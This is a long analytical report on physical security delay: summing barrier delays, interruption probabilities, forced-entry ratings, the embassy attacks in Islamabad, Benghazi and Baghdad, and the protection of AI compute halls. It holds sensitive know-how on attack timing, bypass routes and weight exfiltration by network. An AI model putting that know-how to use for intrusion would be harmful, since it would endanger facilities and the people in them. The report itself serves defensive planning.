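Chapter 3 of the U.S. Department of Defense manual gives a method for calculating the delay of a whole facility from the delay times of its elements. The designer works out the delay of each layer, adds these delays together and compares the total with the time responders need. Whether the delay is long enough also depends on where the alarm sounds, how much the delay times vary, and whether attackers have to go through every layer.

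### From elements to layers to a total

Each layer's delay is the shortest delay of any element in it. The elements to check include the roof and floor in every layer except the site perimeter.

Attackers who get through one layer still face the next, so the delays of successive layers add up. If dᵢⱼ is the delay of element j in layer i, the total delay D is:

D = Σᵢ minⱼ dᵢⱼ

Two layers that each have 15-minute walls and a five-minute door therefore provide 10 minutes of delay.

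If the total is too low, the manual advises designers to start with the weakest element and, usually, with the layers closest to the asset, because inner layers are smaller. A building of 40 by 30 meters has 1,200 square meters of roof to strengthen, while a room of 6 by 5 meters inside it has only 30 square meters of ceiling. An extra minute of delay at the ceiling adds as much to the total as one at the building's shell.

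### How much delay is enough

Designers ask the facility's security staff for the shortest and longest possible response times. The manual then sets the required delay according to the level of protection, which grades how reliably responders must intercept an attack. It also gives a fixed goal in minutes for each level.

| Level of protection | Delay required by response time | Fixed goal | Detection |
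|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | None | None | None specified |
| Low | More than the shortest response time | 1 minute | Sensors at openings such as doors and operable windows |
| Medium | More than the shortest response time | 5 minutes | A complete ring of sensors |
| High | More than the longest response time | 15 minutes | A complete ring with two types of sensor |
| Very high | 25 percent more than the longest response time | 30 minutes | A complete ring with two types of sensor |

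At the low and medium levels, responders arrive in time only if they are quick. Suppose they take between 6 and 15 minutes, with every time in that range equally likely. Seven minutes of delay would satisfy the rule for medium protection, but responders would arrive in time in only about one attack in nine. At the high level they should always arrive in time, provided the alarm sounds at the start of the attack and the delay figures are right. The extra 25 percent at the top level presumably allows for errors in those figures.

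The fixed goals often conflict with the response-time rule. For very high protection, a facility whose responders take at most 15 minutes needs 18.75 minutes of delay under the response-time rule but 30 minutes under the fixed goal. If responders may take up to 40 minutes, the rule requires 50 minutes, but the fixed goal is still 30. The two agree only when the longest response time is 24 minutes.

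The manual describes the fixed figures as "generalized goals" and lets planners adjust them if they are confident about the response times. The response-time rule should therefore take priority wherever those times are known. This matters most at remote sites, where a building could meet the highest fixed goal and still be breached before anyone arrives. Fixed goals are more useful early in a project, and to manufacturers, who can't design a different door for every site's response time.

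### A worked example

Suppose a single-story building contains a protected room, and planners expect attackers at threat severity level III, who have any hand tools and some battery-powered ones. The delay times below, in minutes, come from the manual's tables. The example assumes that nobody can attack the floor from below and that all ducts are too small for a person to get through.

| Layer | Walls | Roof or ceiling | Door | Windows | Delay of the layer |
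|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building | 7 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Inner room | 15 | 15 | 22 | None | 15 |

The building's shell counts as four minutes because of its door and windows. The inner room counts as only 15 minutes, although its vault door is rated at 22. The total is 19 minutes.

If the longest response time is 15 minutes, very high protection requires 18.75 minutes of delay. The design passes by 15 seconds, but only if the alarm sounds as soon as the attackers start on the building's shell. With sensors only on the inner room, 15 minutes of delay would remain after the alarm, and even high protection requires more than 15.

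The manual's worksheet starts at the asset and adds each layer's delay, moving outward, until the total reaches the required delay. The manual calls the last layer added the outermost defense layer, and the sensors go there. In this example, that layer is the building's shell.

A margin of 15 seconds leaves little time for someone to check the alarm on camera and send the response force. The manual doesn't specify whether its response times include those steps. *A guide to LPS 1175* (Moore, 2021) quotes Richard Flint of BRE as saying that delay has to match the sum of the detection and response times. By that test, a designer who has only the travel time from the guard post should add the time for checking and dispatch before using the worksheet.

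Now suppose the owner replaces the vault door with a hollow metal door that lasts five minutes. The inner room then counts as five minutes, and the total falls from 19 minutes to nine, although the walls and ceiling are unchanged. The facility no longer qualifies for high protection, and it qualifies for medium only if the shortest response time is less than nine minutes.

A stronger front door would not make up for the change, because the building's windows also last only four minutes. Strengthening both the door and the windows would add only one minute to the total, because the roof lasts five minutes. Restoring the vault door would add 10 minutes.

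### The last useful alarm

Nuclear security analysts use a similar procedure. According to *Development of a statistically based access delay timeline methodology*, they add up task times backward from the end of the attack until the total just exceeds the response time. This gives the critical detection point, the last point at which an alarm still leaves enough time to respond. In the example, with a 15-minute response, this point is also at the building's shell.

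Attackers who understand this have a reason to be quiet before the critical detection point and fast after it, so the route with the shortest delay is not always their best one. At the manual's low level of protection, for example, the walls have no sensors, and attackers who went through the building's seven-minute wall instead of its four-minute door might set off no alarm until they reached the inner room. The worksheet would show 19 minutes of delay, but only 15 would count. The weakest-element rule works only when the ring of sensors has no gaps, which the manual requires from the medium level upward.

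A fence adds almost nothing to the total delay, but a sensor on it can start the response earlier. The U.S. Department of Defense estimates that a serious attacker could climb a security fence in less than four seconds or cut through it in less than ten. If attackers need 45 seconds to get from the fence to the building, an alarm at the fence would increase the margin in the example from 15 seconds to about a minute.

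How long defenders have to respond depends on what the attackers want. If the attackers must carry something away, the manual allows designers to estimate their escape time, but warns that leaving will probably be much quicker than entering, because attackers can use emergency exits or the holes they have already made. For sabotage, the Sandia method includes the time needed to do the damage. This extra time doesn't help if reaching the asset is enough to compromise it.

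### The chance that responders arrive first

The worksheet treats all times as fixed, but both attackers and responders may be faster or slower than expected. *EASI* (Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption; Bennett, 1977) introduced a way to account for this variation that was simple enough to run on a programmable pocket calculator. A later version for personal computers, *PC-EASI. Adversary Sequence Interruption Model*, defines the probability of interruption as the chance that responders arrive before the attackers finish.

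EASI assumes that delay and response times follow normal distributions, the familiar bell curves. Suppose that the delay D has mean μ_D and standard deviation σ_D, that the response time R has mean μ_R and standard deviation σ_R, and that the two are independent. The chance that responders arrive first is:

P(R < D) = Φ((μ_D − μ_R) / √(σ_D² + σ_R²))

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z.

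Suppose the delay has a mean of 19 minutes and a standard deviation of 4, and the response time has a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 3. The difference between the means is 7 minutes, and the standard deviation of the difference is √(16 + 9), or 5. The chance that responders arrive first is therefore Φ(1.4), or about 0.92.

The 19 minutes comes from the worked example, and the other three numbers are invented. The true average could be higher than 19 minutes, because the manual labels the times in its charts for concrete walls as minimums.

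The result also assumes that someone detects the attack at the start. If the chance of that is 0.9, and there is no later chance to detect it, the probability of interruption falls to 0.92 × 0.9, or about 0.83. The textbook appendix *EASI Model* also includes the chance that the alarm reaches the response force. If that chance is 0.95, the probability of interruption falls to about 0.79. A design that passes the worksheet's strictest test could therefore fail about one time in five, under assumptions that aren't especially pessimistic.

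A second set of sensors, on the inner room, would catch some of the attackers whom the first set missed. For n points where detection is possible, EASI adds up the chances of success at each:

P_I = Σᵢ [(1 − P_D1) … (1 − P_D,i−1)] × P_Di × P_C × P(R < Tᵢ + … + Tₙ)

P_Di is the chance of detection at point i, P_C is the chance that the alarm gets through, and Tᵢ to Tₙ are the times of the remaining tasks. The terms in square brackets give the chance that all earlier sensors missed the attack.

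Suppose that the inner room accounts for 15 of the 19 minutes, with a standard deviation of 3.9 minutes, and that every alarm reaches the responders. An alarm at the room gives them a 0.73 chance of arriving first. With sensors only on the room, the probability of interruption is 0.9 × 0.73, or 0.66. With sensors on both layers, it is 0.83 + 0.1 × 0.66, or 0.89. Sensors on the room are therefore worth adding to those on the outer layer, but can't replace them.

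Using two types of sensor on the same layer can also improve detection. If each detects 90 percent of attacks, their failures are independent, and either can raise the alarm, together they detect 99 percent. If the guards wait for both sensors to trigger before responding, to avoid false alarms, they respond to only 81 percent of attacks.

Better sensors can't compensate for a slow response. Even perfect detection would raise the example's 0.83 only to 0.92. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) finds a similar limit in computer security, using assumed rates. In its model, detection takes 10 seconds on average and harm takes 50. Defenders prevent the harm 83 percent of the time if they can act as soon as they detect the attack, but only 46 percent if they need another 30 seconds. Instant detection would raise the 46 percent only to 55.

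### When fast attackers meet slow responders

Delay and response time may be positively or negatively correlated, although the formula assumes they are independent. A snowstorm could slow both attackers and responders. A well-prepared group might break through quickly and also block the road, so short delays would tend to coincide with long responses.

If ρ is the correlation between the two times, the variance of their difference is σ_D² + σ_R² − 2ρσ_Dσ_R. With a correlation of 0.5, as in the snowstorm, the chance that responders arrive first rises from 0.92 to 0.97. With a correlation of −0.5 it falls to 0.88, and with −1, the worst case, it falls to 0.84. Planners usually fear the prepared group most, so 0.92 is probably too optimistic for that group.

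The normal distribution allows times below zero. This hardly matters for a total of 19 minutes with a standard deviation of four, but for a single door with a mean of four minutes and a standard deviation of three, it would imply a 9 percent chance of a negative time. The Sandia researchers instead used a lognormal distribution, which allows only positive times.

### What a pass/fail rating leaves out

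A rating in minutes is a threshold, so it does not provide the average delay or the spread that these calculations need. If the example's delay had a standard deviation of eight minutes instead of four, with the same mean, the chance that responders arrive first would fall from 0.92 to 0.79. With a 0.9 probability of detection, the probability of interruption would be 0.71.

Estimating the spread requires several tests that each continue until the barrier fails. In one demonstration, *Development of a statistically based access delay timeline methodology* used real test times for seven barriers, which took 28 separate tasks to defeat. Most tasks had three to five tests, but the number ranged from one to 12.

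Adding up the average times gave 3,227 seconds, or about 54 minutes. Halving the averages, a common precaution to allow for very capable attackers, gave 27 minutes. Bayesian statistics, which combine test results with prior assumptions, gave an estimated distribution of the total time. Its median was 58 minutes, and 95 percent of it lay between 38 minutes and almost four hours.

The choice of method could reverse a decision. If the alarm sounded at the start of the attack and responders needed 35 minutes, the facility would fail by the halved figure but have a better than 97 percent chance of holding out long enough by the statistical estimate. The statistical estimate is probably more accurate for typical attackers, since a group is unlikely to do all 28 tasks at its fastest. But the halved figure is meant for exceptional attackers, who would be fast at most of the tasks, and the statistical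 model doesn't account for this because it treats the tasks as independent.

The upper end of the range is unreliable, but planners care most about the lower end. One barrier accounted for 71 percent of the average total, and its estimate ranged from 22 minutes to three hours. With so few tests, the three-hour limit depends heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution.

Other researchers simulate the uncertainty. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency's *A Probabilistic Expression for Physical Protection Performance* (2014) extends EASI by also treating the chances of detection, communication and timely response as uncertain. The researchers ran 5,000 trials for a hypothetical nuclear facility with 10 barriers and obtained a distribution for the probability of interruption instead of a single value. Tsvetkov proposes simulating attackers' and responders' times separately for each scenario at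 a nuclear facility, then calculating the chance that responders arrive too late after the critical detection point.

Such models can include details that a worksheet can't. *iFAN Ecosystem* (2026), which describes a simulated environment for nuclear plants, criticizes conventional analysis for relying on static models and tightly constrained field tests. But a simulation still needs an estimate of how long a door lasts. If the only evidence is that the door passed a single 15-minute test, that estimate is a guess, and running the model 5,000 times doesn't improve it.

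### Do three layers give 14 minutes?

An article in City Security Magazine and Moore's guide both treat the total delay as the sum of the layers' delays, but neither reports a test of several layers in a row. In the magazine's example, three layers rated F1, F3 and F10 under LPS 1175 would provide 14 minutes of delay against category F tools. Under the older ratings, the owner would have had to buy three 10-minute layers, or 30 minutes in total. Humphreys presents easier layering as a main benefit of the new ratings.

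Fourteen minutes is a reasonable minimum if the attackers must go through all three layers, every element of each layer matches its rating, and the attackers have no better tools and no more people than the test allowed. The alarm must also sound at the first layer. If it sounds at the second, 13 minutes remain, and if it sounds at the third, 10.

The 14-minute minimum is not guaranteed, because a product may fail before its rated time. If each of the three products has an independent 90 percent chance of lasting its rated time, the chance that all three do is about 73 percent. The total may still reach 14 minutes in many of the other cases, because one barrier's extra time can make up for another's shortfall, so 73 percent is a lower bound on the chance of getting the full 14 minutes.

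The real delay may also be longer, because in the laboratory a fresh team with a full set of tools attacks each product separately. At a facility, the same people reach the third barrier after working on two others, and they must carry their equipment, up to 25 kilograms each in category F. The Defense Department's manual also counts the effort of moving tools through successive barriers as a benefit of having several.

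The size of this benefit is hard to estimate. The Sandia researchers list fatigue, heavy loads, noise and time pressure among the factors that slow attackers, but warn that the effects differ greatly between people. They still suggest, based on studies of nuclear plant emergencies, that analysts could double task times for high-stress conditions. However, the studies they cite support doubling the error rate, not the task time. If a task takes 10 minutes and a mistake adds another 10, doubling the chance of a mistake from 10 to 20 percent raises the average time only from 11 minutes to 12. A planner should therefore treat fatigue and stress as a margin of unknown size, and not add minutes for them.

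Practice, by contrast, made people faster at repeated tasks in some of the experiments behind Sandia's data. Attackers might get the same kind of practice from several identical doors in a row, which the Defense Department suggests where one door isn't enough. This is less of a concern with LPS 1175, because BRE's testers make exploratory attacks before the one that counts.

### Shared roofs and changed tools

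Adding the delays of two layers can overstate the protection if the layers share a surface. In the worked example, suppose the inner room has no ceiling of its own and relies on the building's five-minute roof. The worksheet would add four minutes for the building to five for the room, to get nine. But attackers on the roof could enter the room directly, so the true delay is five minutes. Even if the builders put a 15-minute slab over the room, attackers could skip the building's other elements, so the delay would be 15 minutes instead of 19.

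To address this problem, the manual requires every route, whether through the roof or the walls and doors, to meet the required delay. *Development of a statistically based access delay timeline methodology* gives the example of a wall that separates the innermost enclosure from an outer part of the building. Attackers who breach it can bypass the room in between. A designer should therefore trace each complete route to the asset and use the shortest total delay. Adding up the delays layer by layer gives the same answer only when each layer fully surrounds the next and they share no surfaces.

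Ratings for different tools can't simply be added either. If an F10 layer surrounds a C5 layer, the combination should provide 15 minutes against one attacker with category C tools. Against two attackers with category F tools, the ratings support only the F10 layer's 10 minutes, because nobody has tested the C5 product against such tools, and it might last three minutes or a few seconds. A total is valid only for the lightest set of tools and the smallest team used to test any of the layers.

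New tools are a more serious problem, because they can weaken every layer at once. Hilson argues in *Security Perimeters* that LPS 1175 tests products against defined sets of tools, while battery technology now lets criminals buy professional-grade cutting equipment for less than £200. The criticism applies most strongly to products rated below category D, the first category whose tool set includes battery-powered grinders. Three layers rated C5 might appear to give 15 minutes, but they would give only three if a grinder cut each layer's time to one minute.

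Extra layers protect well against a single badly made door, because the other layers still work, but much less well if all the layers depend on the same wrong assumption about attackers' tools. Building successive layers from different materials reduces that risk. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, a barrier that combines materials such as steel, wood and concrete can add significant delay because attackers need more than one tool to get through it. By the same reasoning, a steel outer barrier and a concrete inner one should be better than two barriers of the same material, although the planner would still need test results for both against the tools attackers are likely to bring.

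## How have embassy barriers held up in real attacks?

An attack on an embassy tests the whole facility, including its guards and the host country's response, but it rarely shows how long any one door can delay attackers. Public accounts also seldom give the door's rating. Three attacks are documented well enough for at least a partial timeline: those on the embassy in Islamabad in 1979, the US mission in Benghazi in 2012 and the embassy in Baghdad in 2019. Each time, attackers got past the outer barriers but not the innermost ones. In Benghazi, two men still died of smoke inhalation after sheltering behind a gate that the attackers never opened.

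### Islamabad, November 21, 1979

This attack came before the State Department had a forced-entry standard, so none of the embassy's barriers had a State rating. It began at about 1 p.m. According to Time's *Flames Engulf the U.S. Embassy in Pakistan*, police arrived about an hour later, found they were outnumbered and left. A first-person account from inside the embassy, also in Time, puts the break-in at 2:23 p.m. The seven Marine guards retreated to the third floor under cover of tear gas, and the staff sheltered in the communications vault.

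The ambassador, who was at home, radioed the people inside that the Pakistani army was a few minutes away. Troops arrived at 4 p.m., well over an hour later, and stood to one side. The crowd did not leave until night, when the embassy was on fire.

Neither account shows when the crowd began attacking the embassy building itself, so the 83 minutes between the start of the attack and the break-in can't be used as a delay time for its doors. The vault sheltered people for about five hours, according to Brookings' *1979*, but nobody recorded how much of that time the attackers spent trying to open it. Estimates of the number of people inside range from about 90, in Time's news report and the DEA Museum's *Attacking America*, to more than 130 in ADST, an archive of diplomats' oral histories, and about 140 in Brookings.

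Rioters set fire to every building and spared only two vaults, according to the DEA Museum. Six people died, by ADST's count: a Marine, an Army warrant officer, two Pakistani employees and two protesters. The warrant officer was in his apartment when it burned, not in the vault.

The soldiers stood aside, so holding out until 4 p.m. would not have been enough. The vault held until the crowd left.

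### Benghazi, September 11–12, 2012

The Benghazi mission occupied several villas on a walled compound of about eight acres (3.2 hectares). The State Department appointed the Accountability Review Board for Benghazi to investigate the attack. The board's timeline is the most detailed public record of an attack on a US mission's barriers, although its times are approximate.

| Local time | Event |
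|---|---|
| 21:42 | A police car leaves the main gate. At about the same time, dozens of attackers enter, and a security officer sees them on camera and sounds the alarm |
| 21:45–22:00 | Attackers burn the militia guards' quarters and move on to the ambassador's villa |
| Shortly after 22:00 | Smoke from the villa appears on a security camera |
| 22:05 | A US security team leaves an annex elsewhere in the city to help |
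| About 22:40 | A few friendly militia members reach the villa |
| 23:30 | The mission's five security agents reach the annex |
| 05:00 | A seven-person team from the embassy in Tripoli reaches the annex |
| Before 05:15 | Mortar fire kills two security officers on an annex roof |
| 06:30 | The remaining Americans leave for the airport |

The compound's outer wall gave no useful delay. The board could not determine how the attackers opened the main gate, but the speed of their entry suggests that fleeing guards may have left the pedestrian entrance open. Guards had left it unlatched before. Detection was also poor because the camera monitor in the guard booth was broken, and new cameras were still in their boxes because no technician had come to install them.

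Inside the villa, an agent took Ambassador Chris Stevens and Sean Smith, an information officer, into a safe area behind a steel gate. Attackers broke through the villa's front door, banged on the gate and left. At another building, a group tried and failed to break down the door of the operations center, where other agents were sheltering. The board judged that both barriers had worked as intended.

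No public record gives a forced-entry rating for the gate or the door. The mission's recent upgrades included some locally made steel doors, which are unlikely to have been certified FE/BR products. The board also doesn't record how long anyone worked on either barrier. A gate may survive some banging because it is very strong or because the attackers give up, so the case is weak evidence of how many minutes either barrier would have lasted.

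Meanwhile, the attackers had set fires in the villa, and smoke filled the safe area. The agent crawled to a window, opened its grille and got out, but Stevens and Smith did not follow. The agent went back in several times but could not find them.

### Baghdad, December 31, 2019

Supporters of an Iran-backed militia attacked the US embassy in Baghdad two days after US airstrikes on the group. They marched unimpeded into the Green Zone, the high-security district around the embassy, according to DW's *Protesters withdraw from US Embassy in Iraq*.

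Accounts conflict on how far the protesters got at the US embassy in Baghdad. The BBC cites an Associated Press report that the crowd smashed open a gate and dozens of people pushed about 5 meters (16 feet) into a corridor leading to the main building before tear gas drove them back. It also cites a US official who denied that the compound was breached and said people used a ladder to climb a wall and reach a reception area outside the compound. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Protesters attack US Embassy in Baghdad after airstrikes* (2019) reports a smashed main door and a fire in the reception area. In Army Times' *Photos reveal damage to US embassy in Baghdad following attack* (2020), a State Department spokesperson says protesters never breached the embassy, but the article adds that they entered the larger compound. Most of these accounts are consistent if "the embassy" means the main building.

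Daily Sabah's *Iraqi protesters try to storm US embassy after airstrikes* (2019) reports that about 30 Iraqi soldiers arrived hours after the violence began and took up positions away from the breached area. Iraq's national security adviser was among the protesters. Axios' *U.S. to send "additional forces" after embassy in Baghdad attacked by protesters* gives a somewhat more favorable account of the Iraqi response, placing special forces around the main gate. About 100 Marines flew in, according to Michigan Public (2019). The crowd camped outside overnight, lit another fire on the reception roof the next day, and left after the paramilitary leadership called for a withdrawal.

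The fires at the US embassy in Iraq damaged a reception room, a checkpoint and an entrance. BuzzFeed News' *These Photos Show How Destructive The US Embassy Attack In Iraq Was* reports no injuries among diplomatic staff. No public record gives a rating for the gate, the reception area's doors or the main building's shell.

The reception area took damage that might otherwise have reached the offices. Reception buildings stand at the edge of the compound because visitors have to pass through them, so a crowd reaches them first. The crowd apparently never made a sustained attack on the main building, so that building's survival is better evidence for the value of outer layers and armed guards than for barriers resisting forced entry for any particular number of minutes.

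### Smoke behind a door that holds

A longer-lasting gate would probably not have saved Stevens and Smith. Smoke was visible outside the villa about 20 minutes after the alarm, before the annex team had left its base. The earlier condition for a successful defense, that D − t must be at least R, is sufficient only if people behind an intact barrier are safe. If S is the time they can survive there after the alarm, the useful delay is the smaller of D − t and S. If S was 25 minutes in Benghazi, then with the alarm at the start of the attack, a 60-minute gate would have given the men no more time than a 30-minute one.

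US staff in Benghazi had faced this danger before, when a mob besieged the US consulate there in June 1967. According to a witness the board quotes, intruders came in through broken windows, and ten people locked themselves in a vault with a steel combination door. The witness most feared that the crowd would find the generator's gasoline and use it against the vault. That did not happen, but smoke drifted in, and the people inside realized that the building was on fire.

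In the 2012 attack, a second exit mattered as much as the gate. Workers had recently fitted the safe area's window grilles with exits. The surviving agent escaped through one, and rescuers used it to go back in. Opening a different window, in a bathroom, drew in more smoke. A fixed grille might have resisted attackers for longer, but the agent would probably have died too. A grille's rating in minutes would not show whether people can escape through it.

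The board found that a lack of fire safety equipment had severely reduced the two men's chances of escape. The rescuers had no breathing apparatus either. The board recommended a plan for dealing with fire used as a weapon against diplomatic buildings, including a review of safe haven standards. It also recommended better equipment for safe areas in older and high-threat buildings.

### Buildings outside the standards

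The State Department classed the Benghazi mission as a temporary, residential facility, although people also worked there full-time. That status exempted it from the standards for offices and made it ineligible for the buildings bureau's security upgrade funding. The Bureau of Diplomatic Security found other money for a higher wall, the safe-area gate and other improvements. The review board still judged the compound far below the Overseas Security Policy Board's standards on the day of the attack. It also criticized officials in Washington for overestimating the effect of these upgrades while failing to meet repeated requests for more agents.

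Other missions also had substandard buildings, often without the required exceptions to the standards. In its 2014 audit, GAO reviewed 43 offices and warehouses at 10 dangerous posts, and none met every standard. Of the 21 that needed exceptions, 18 had none on file. All nine warehouses that needed exceptions lacked them, as did all nine buildings on embassy and consulate compounds. GAO chose posts with older, acquired or temporary buildings, so these proportions don't apply to US missions in general.

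At one post, GAO found that a medical clinic had moved to a house that met none of the forced-entry and ballistic standards for offices. The post had not updated its approval, which was for running the clinic in a safe haven container with 60 minutes of forced-entry and ballistic protection. At another post, the security officer responsible for inspecting buildings didn't know how to determine an FE/BR door's level of protection.

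Some buildings exceeded the standards. At a post with a medium threat of political violence, an agency that leased two office floors installed doors and a guard booth with 15 minutes of protection. The standards required this much protection for such offices only where the threat was critical, but the agency had decided that the standards did not match the danger it faced.

Temporary buildings remained a problem a decade after Benghazi. The State Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Physical Security Standards for Department of State Temporary Structures* (2023) found that the Department had no complete inventory of them at the posts it examined, and that some lacked required waivers or exceptions. Temporary structures range from hardened containers designed to resist blast, gunfire and forced entry to ordinary housing made from shipping containers. During rocket attacks on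 the Baghdad embassy in March 2008, many employees slept on the embassy floor instead of in their trailers.

The same audit reported a backlog of more than 800 unfinished physical security surveys in May 2023. The Department relies mainly on these surveys to learn when a building doesn't meet security standards. It has since implemented at least one of the audit's recommendations, a process for following up on survey notes about missing or outdated waivers and exceptions, according to the State Department Office of Inspector General's *AUD-SI-23-30-06*.

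### Promises and repairs that nobody checks

Posts that get waivers or exceptions seem to keep most of their promises to reduce the risk in other ways. Geisel (2013), then the Department's deputy inspector general, reported in *Review of Overseas Security Policy Board Exceptions* that only a few of the 27 posts reviewed had broken the conditions of their approvals, mostly in minor ways. GAO found unfulfilled conditions in three of the 32 approval packages it examined. One post had promised in 2010 to raise and reinforce its perimeter wall and put shatter-resistant film on every window, but had finished none of this work when GAO visited.

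Poor records were more common. In Geisel's review, about a third of the posts' waiver and exception records did not match those in Washington. The Bureau had more than 1,000 on file, dating back to 1987, including some for buildings that no longer existed. Accurate records matter because a planner who adds up delay times needs to know which doors and walls a building has.

The State Department cut the average time to approve a request from 416 workdays for requests made in 2018 to 66 for those made in 2023, according to its Office of Inspector General. But headquarters staff told the inspectors that they knew a post had carried out its promised measures only if the post's security officer reported it or a colleague visited and saw them. The Bureau agreed to introduce formal checks and expected to finish by January 2025.

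The inspectors also could not find approved exceptions for at least 14 recommendations about security deficiencies at seven posts. Bureau staff said a post could choose whether to request an exception if a future construction project would fix the problem, but the written rules do not allow that choice. Without an exception, a building may keep a weak door for years while it waits for construction, and no senior official has to accept the risk.

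The altered locks in Kabul show how a similar gap can affect a rated door. The construction contract required the builder to replace any altered lock part in full. The formal process ended when the Bureau of Diplomatic Security accepted the construction office's assurance that the doors worked. Until 2003, the Bureau made a final inspection to confirm such repairs. The State Department Office of Inspector General recommended bringing back a follow-up inspection. The construction office disagreed but conceded that the repair had taken too long. A return visit would have cost little compared with the embassy's construction contracts, which were worth about $800 million.

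### Did the barriers save lives or only postpone the loss?

In Islamabad, the vault almost certainly saved many lives. A crowd that had already killed people and burned the compound could not reach the 90 or more people inside it. The operations center door in Benghazi probably saved the agents behind it, who later joined the search for Stevens and Smith. In Baghdad, the outer buildings and the Marines' tear gas gave the staff time, and none of them were hurt.

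The pessimistic reading fits the buildings better. Several hours of delay did not save the Islamabad embassy, because the soldiers who came did not act. In Benghazi, the planned response largely failed. The militia that the mission paid as a quick reaction force had barracks less than 2 kilometers away, yet its first few members took nearly an hour to reach the villa. The annex team came sooner, but it was not part of the mission's formal security plan. The House Intelligence Committee's *HPSCI January 2014 Update on Benghazi* (2014) found that the team "almost certainly saved lives". A planner who calculated the required delay from the militia's distance would have been badly wrong and would have left out the annex team.

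Delay can also succeed without a response, if attackers give up first. Let Q be the time from the alarm until the attackers have gone and it is safe to come out. People behind a barrier then survive if:

min(D − t, S) ≥ min(R, Q)

In Islamabad, no effective force arrived, so R was in effect unlimited, but the crowd eventually left. In Baghdad, the crowd's leaders called off the attack after a day. In Benghazi, the men who banged on the safe-area gate soon moved on, but the fire they had set kept burning, and the safe area became deadly before it was safe to leave and before rescuers arrived.

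Planners can't rely on a short Q, because a group that wants a particular person or object has more reason to stay than a crowd, which may tire or obey a call to withdraw. The optimistic reading therefore seems right for people who need to survive a riot in a room with breathable air. Extra minutes do much less to protect the building around them, or anything they can't take into the vault or destroy in time, unless someone is coming to stop the attack.

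### Attacks that leave no record

These cases overrepresent attacks that caused serious harm or damage. The Bureau of Diplomatic Security counted 336 attacks on US personnel and facilities between January 1998 and December 2013, according to GAO. Only 12 attacks from 1998 to mid-2014 led to accountability review boards. The law calls for a board after serious injury, death or significant destruction, so an attack that a door stops early rarely leads to an inquiry. Many of the 336 attacks may also have targeted people away from any building.

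In September 2012, the month of the Benghazi attack, attackers also struck US facilities in Sudan, Tunisia, Yemen and Egypt. The board that reviewed the Benghazi attack was still the most recent one in mid-2014, so no later board had examined how the barriers at those other posts performed.

The official record could make barriers look far worse than they are if boards investigate failures more often than successes. As an invented example, suppose attackers reach the barriers of 100 embassy buildings, and the barriers hold in 90 cases and fail in 10. If boards investigate three of the successes and nine of the failures, barriers will have failed in 75 percent of the investigated cases, although the true failure rate is 10 percent.

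Counting the attacks that barriers deterred is even harder. If a group looks at a hardened embassy and chooses a hotel instead, the embassy has no record of it, and the barriers may only have moved the attack to the hotel. Comparing posts with strong and weak barriers doesn't solve the problem, because the Department puts its strongest barriers where it expects the most attacks, so the better-protected posts could show more of them.

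The Department could improve the evidence by recording every attack on a building, including failed ones. Each record would list the barrier the attackers reached, its rating, the tools they used, how long they worked and why they stopped. Even a few dozen records would show whether rated doors last as long against real crowds as they do against test teams.

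## What would the barriers of an AI compute hall have to delay?

An embassy's barriers mainly protect people. In a compute hall, attackers are more likely to want the machines or the data on them, above all the weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies the weights and has suitable computers can run the model without its developer's permission. The attackers' goal determines how much delay a hall needs and whether guards who arrive late can still help.

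### When is the attack over?

Thieves who want servers or storage drives succeed only once they have carried them away, so guards can still stop them inside the hall or on the way out. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organization RAND, describes a break-in at a Chicago data facility, the fourth there in two years, in which attackers incapacitated the guard and stole thousands of dollars' worth of server equipment. If stolen drives hold only encrypted data and the owner keeps the keys elsewhere, the thieves have the hardware but probably can't read the data.

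Attackers who copy weights from a running machine can send them out over a network before they leave. The theft is then complete when the transfer ends, and arresting them afterward doesn't bring the data back. If they copy the weights to a drive instead, they still have to escape with it. Transfer time depends on the size of the data and the speed of the connection. One terabyte takes a little over 13 minutes to send at 10 gigabits per second, but only 80 seconds at 100. An encryption key is small enough to send almost instantly, and it may be all that attackers need if they already have an encrypted copy of the weights.

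Attackers who plant a device want it to stay hidden, so they need to get in and out unnoticed. RAND cites a group who posed as overnight janitors at a London bank and installed keyloggers, which record what people type, to try to steal hundreds of millions of pounds. If attackers break a door, the owner knows to search. Finding the device can defeat the attack even after the intruders have gone, but the search may require taking many machines out of service.

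*Data centre physical perimeter and building risks for owners*, from Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), reflects this difference. Against forcible attack, it recommends deterring, detecting and delaying the attackers. Against espionage, it puts detection ahead of delay and recommends placing the protective layers as close to the asset as possible, because spies measure success differently.

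Saboteurs can do damage as soon as they reach the equipment, and some may not care about escaping. Guards who arrive partway through can only limit the damage. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, warn that the failure of a single computer can set off a cascade that halts a training run lasting several weeks, but they also say that hardware failures happen daily at such sites. Operators routinely save copies of a partly trained model, so minor sabotage might set training back by hours, though a fire could destroy the hall.

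| Goal | When the attack is complete | Must the attackers escape? | Does interruption after entry help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steal servers or drives | When the equipment is out of the defenders' reach | Yes | Yes, until the thieves get away |
| Copy weights | When a usable copy is out of the defenders' reach | Only if they carry the copy | Yes, until the transfer ends or the carrier gets away |
| Plant a device | When the device is working and nobody suspects it | Yes, and unnoticed | Yes, if the defenders then find the device |
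| Destroy equipment | Damage builds up from the first minute | No | Partly, by limiting the damage |

Suppose a hall's barriers hold for eight minutes, the alarm sounds at the first blow, and guards arrive 12 minutes later. Thieves who need three minutes to collect drives and two to leave would finish at 13 minutes, so the guards would catch them. Saboteurs would have four minutes in the hall before the guards arrived. Intruders who need a minute to connect to a machine and then send a terabyte at 100 gigabits per second would finish at 10 minutes and 20 seconds, also before the guards arrived.

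The owner could prevent that last theft with a stronger door or a slower connection. At 100 megabits per second, a terabyte takes about 22 hours to send, far longer than any door holds. The attackers would then have to carry the copy out, which gives the guards a chance to stop them. Limiting outgoing data would not prevent sabotage or the theft of a cryptographic key, which is small enough to send quickly even over a slow connection.

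### What published guidance asks for

RAND's 2024 report defined five security levels by the attackers a system should withstand, from amateurs at SL1 to the top-priority operations of the most capable states at SL5. SL1 relies on whatever physical security a cloud provider has. SL2 calls for guarded data centers that admit only authorized people and log visitors. SL3 adds frequent sweeps for intruders, routine sweeps for unauthorized devices, and tests in which people try to get into the building. SL4 adds more guards and electronic surveillance, logs of all access, and a ban on devices near the machines that hold the model weights.

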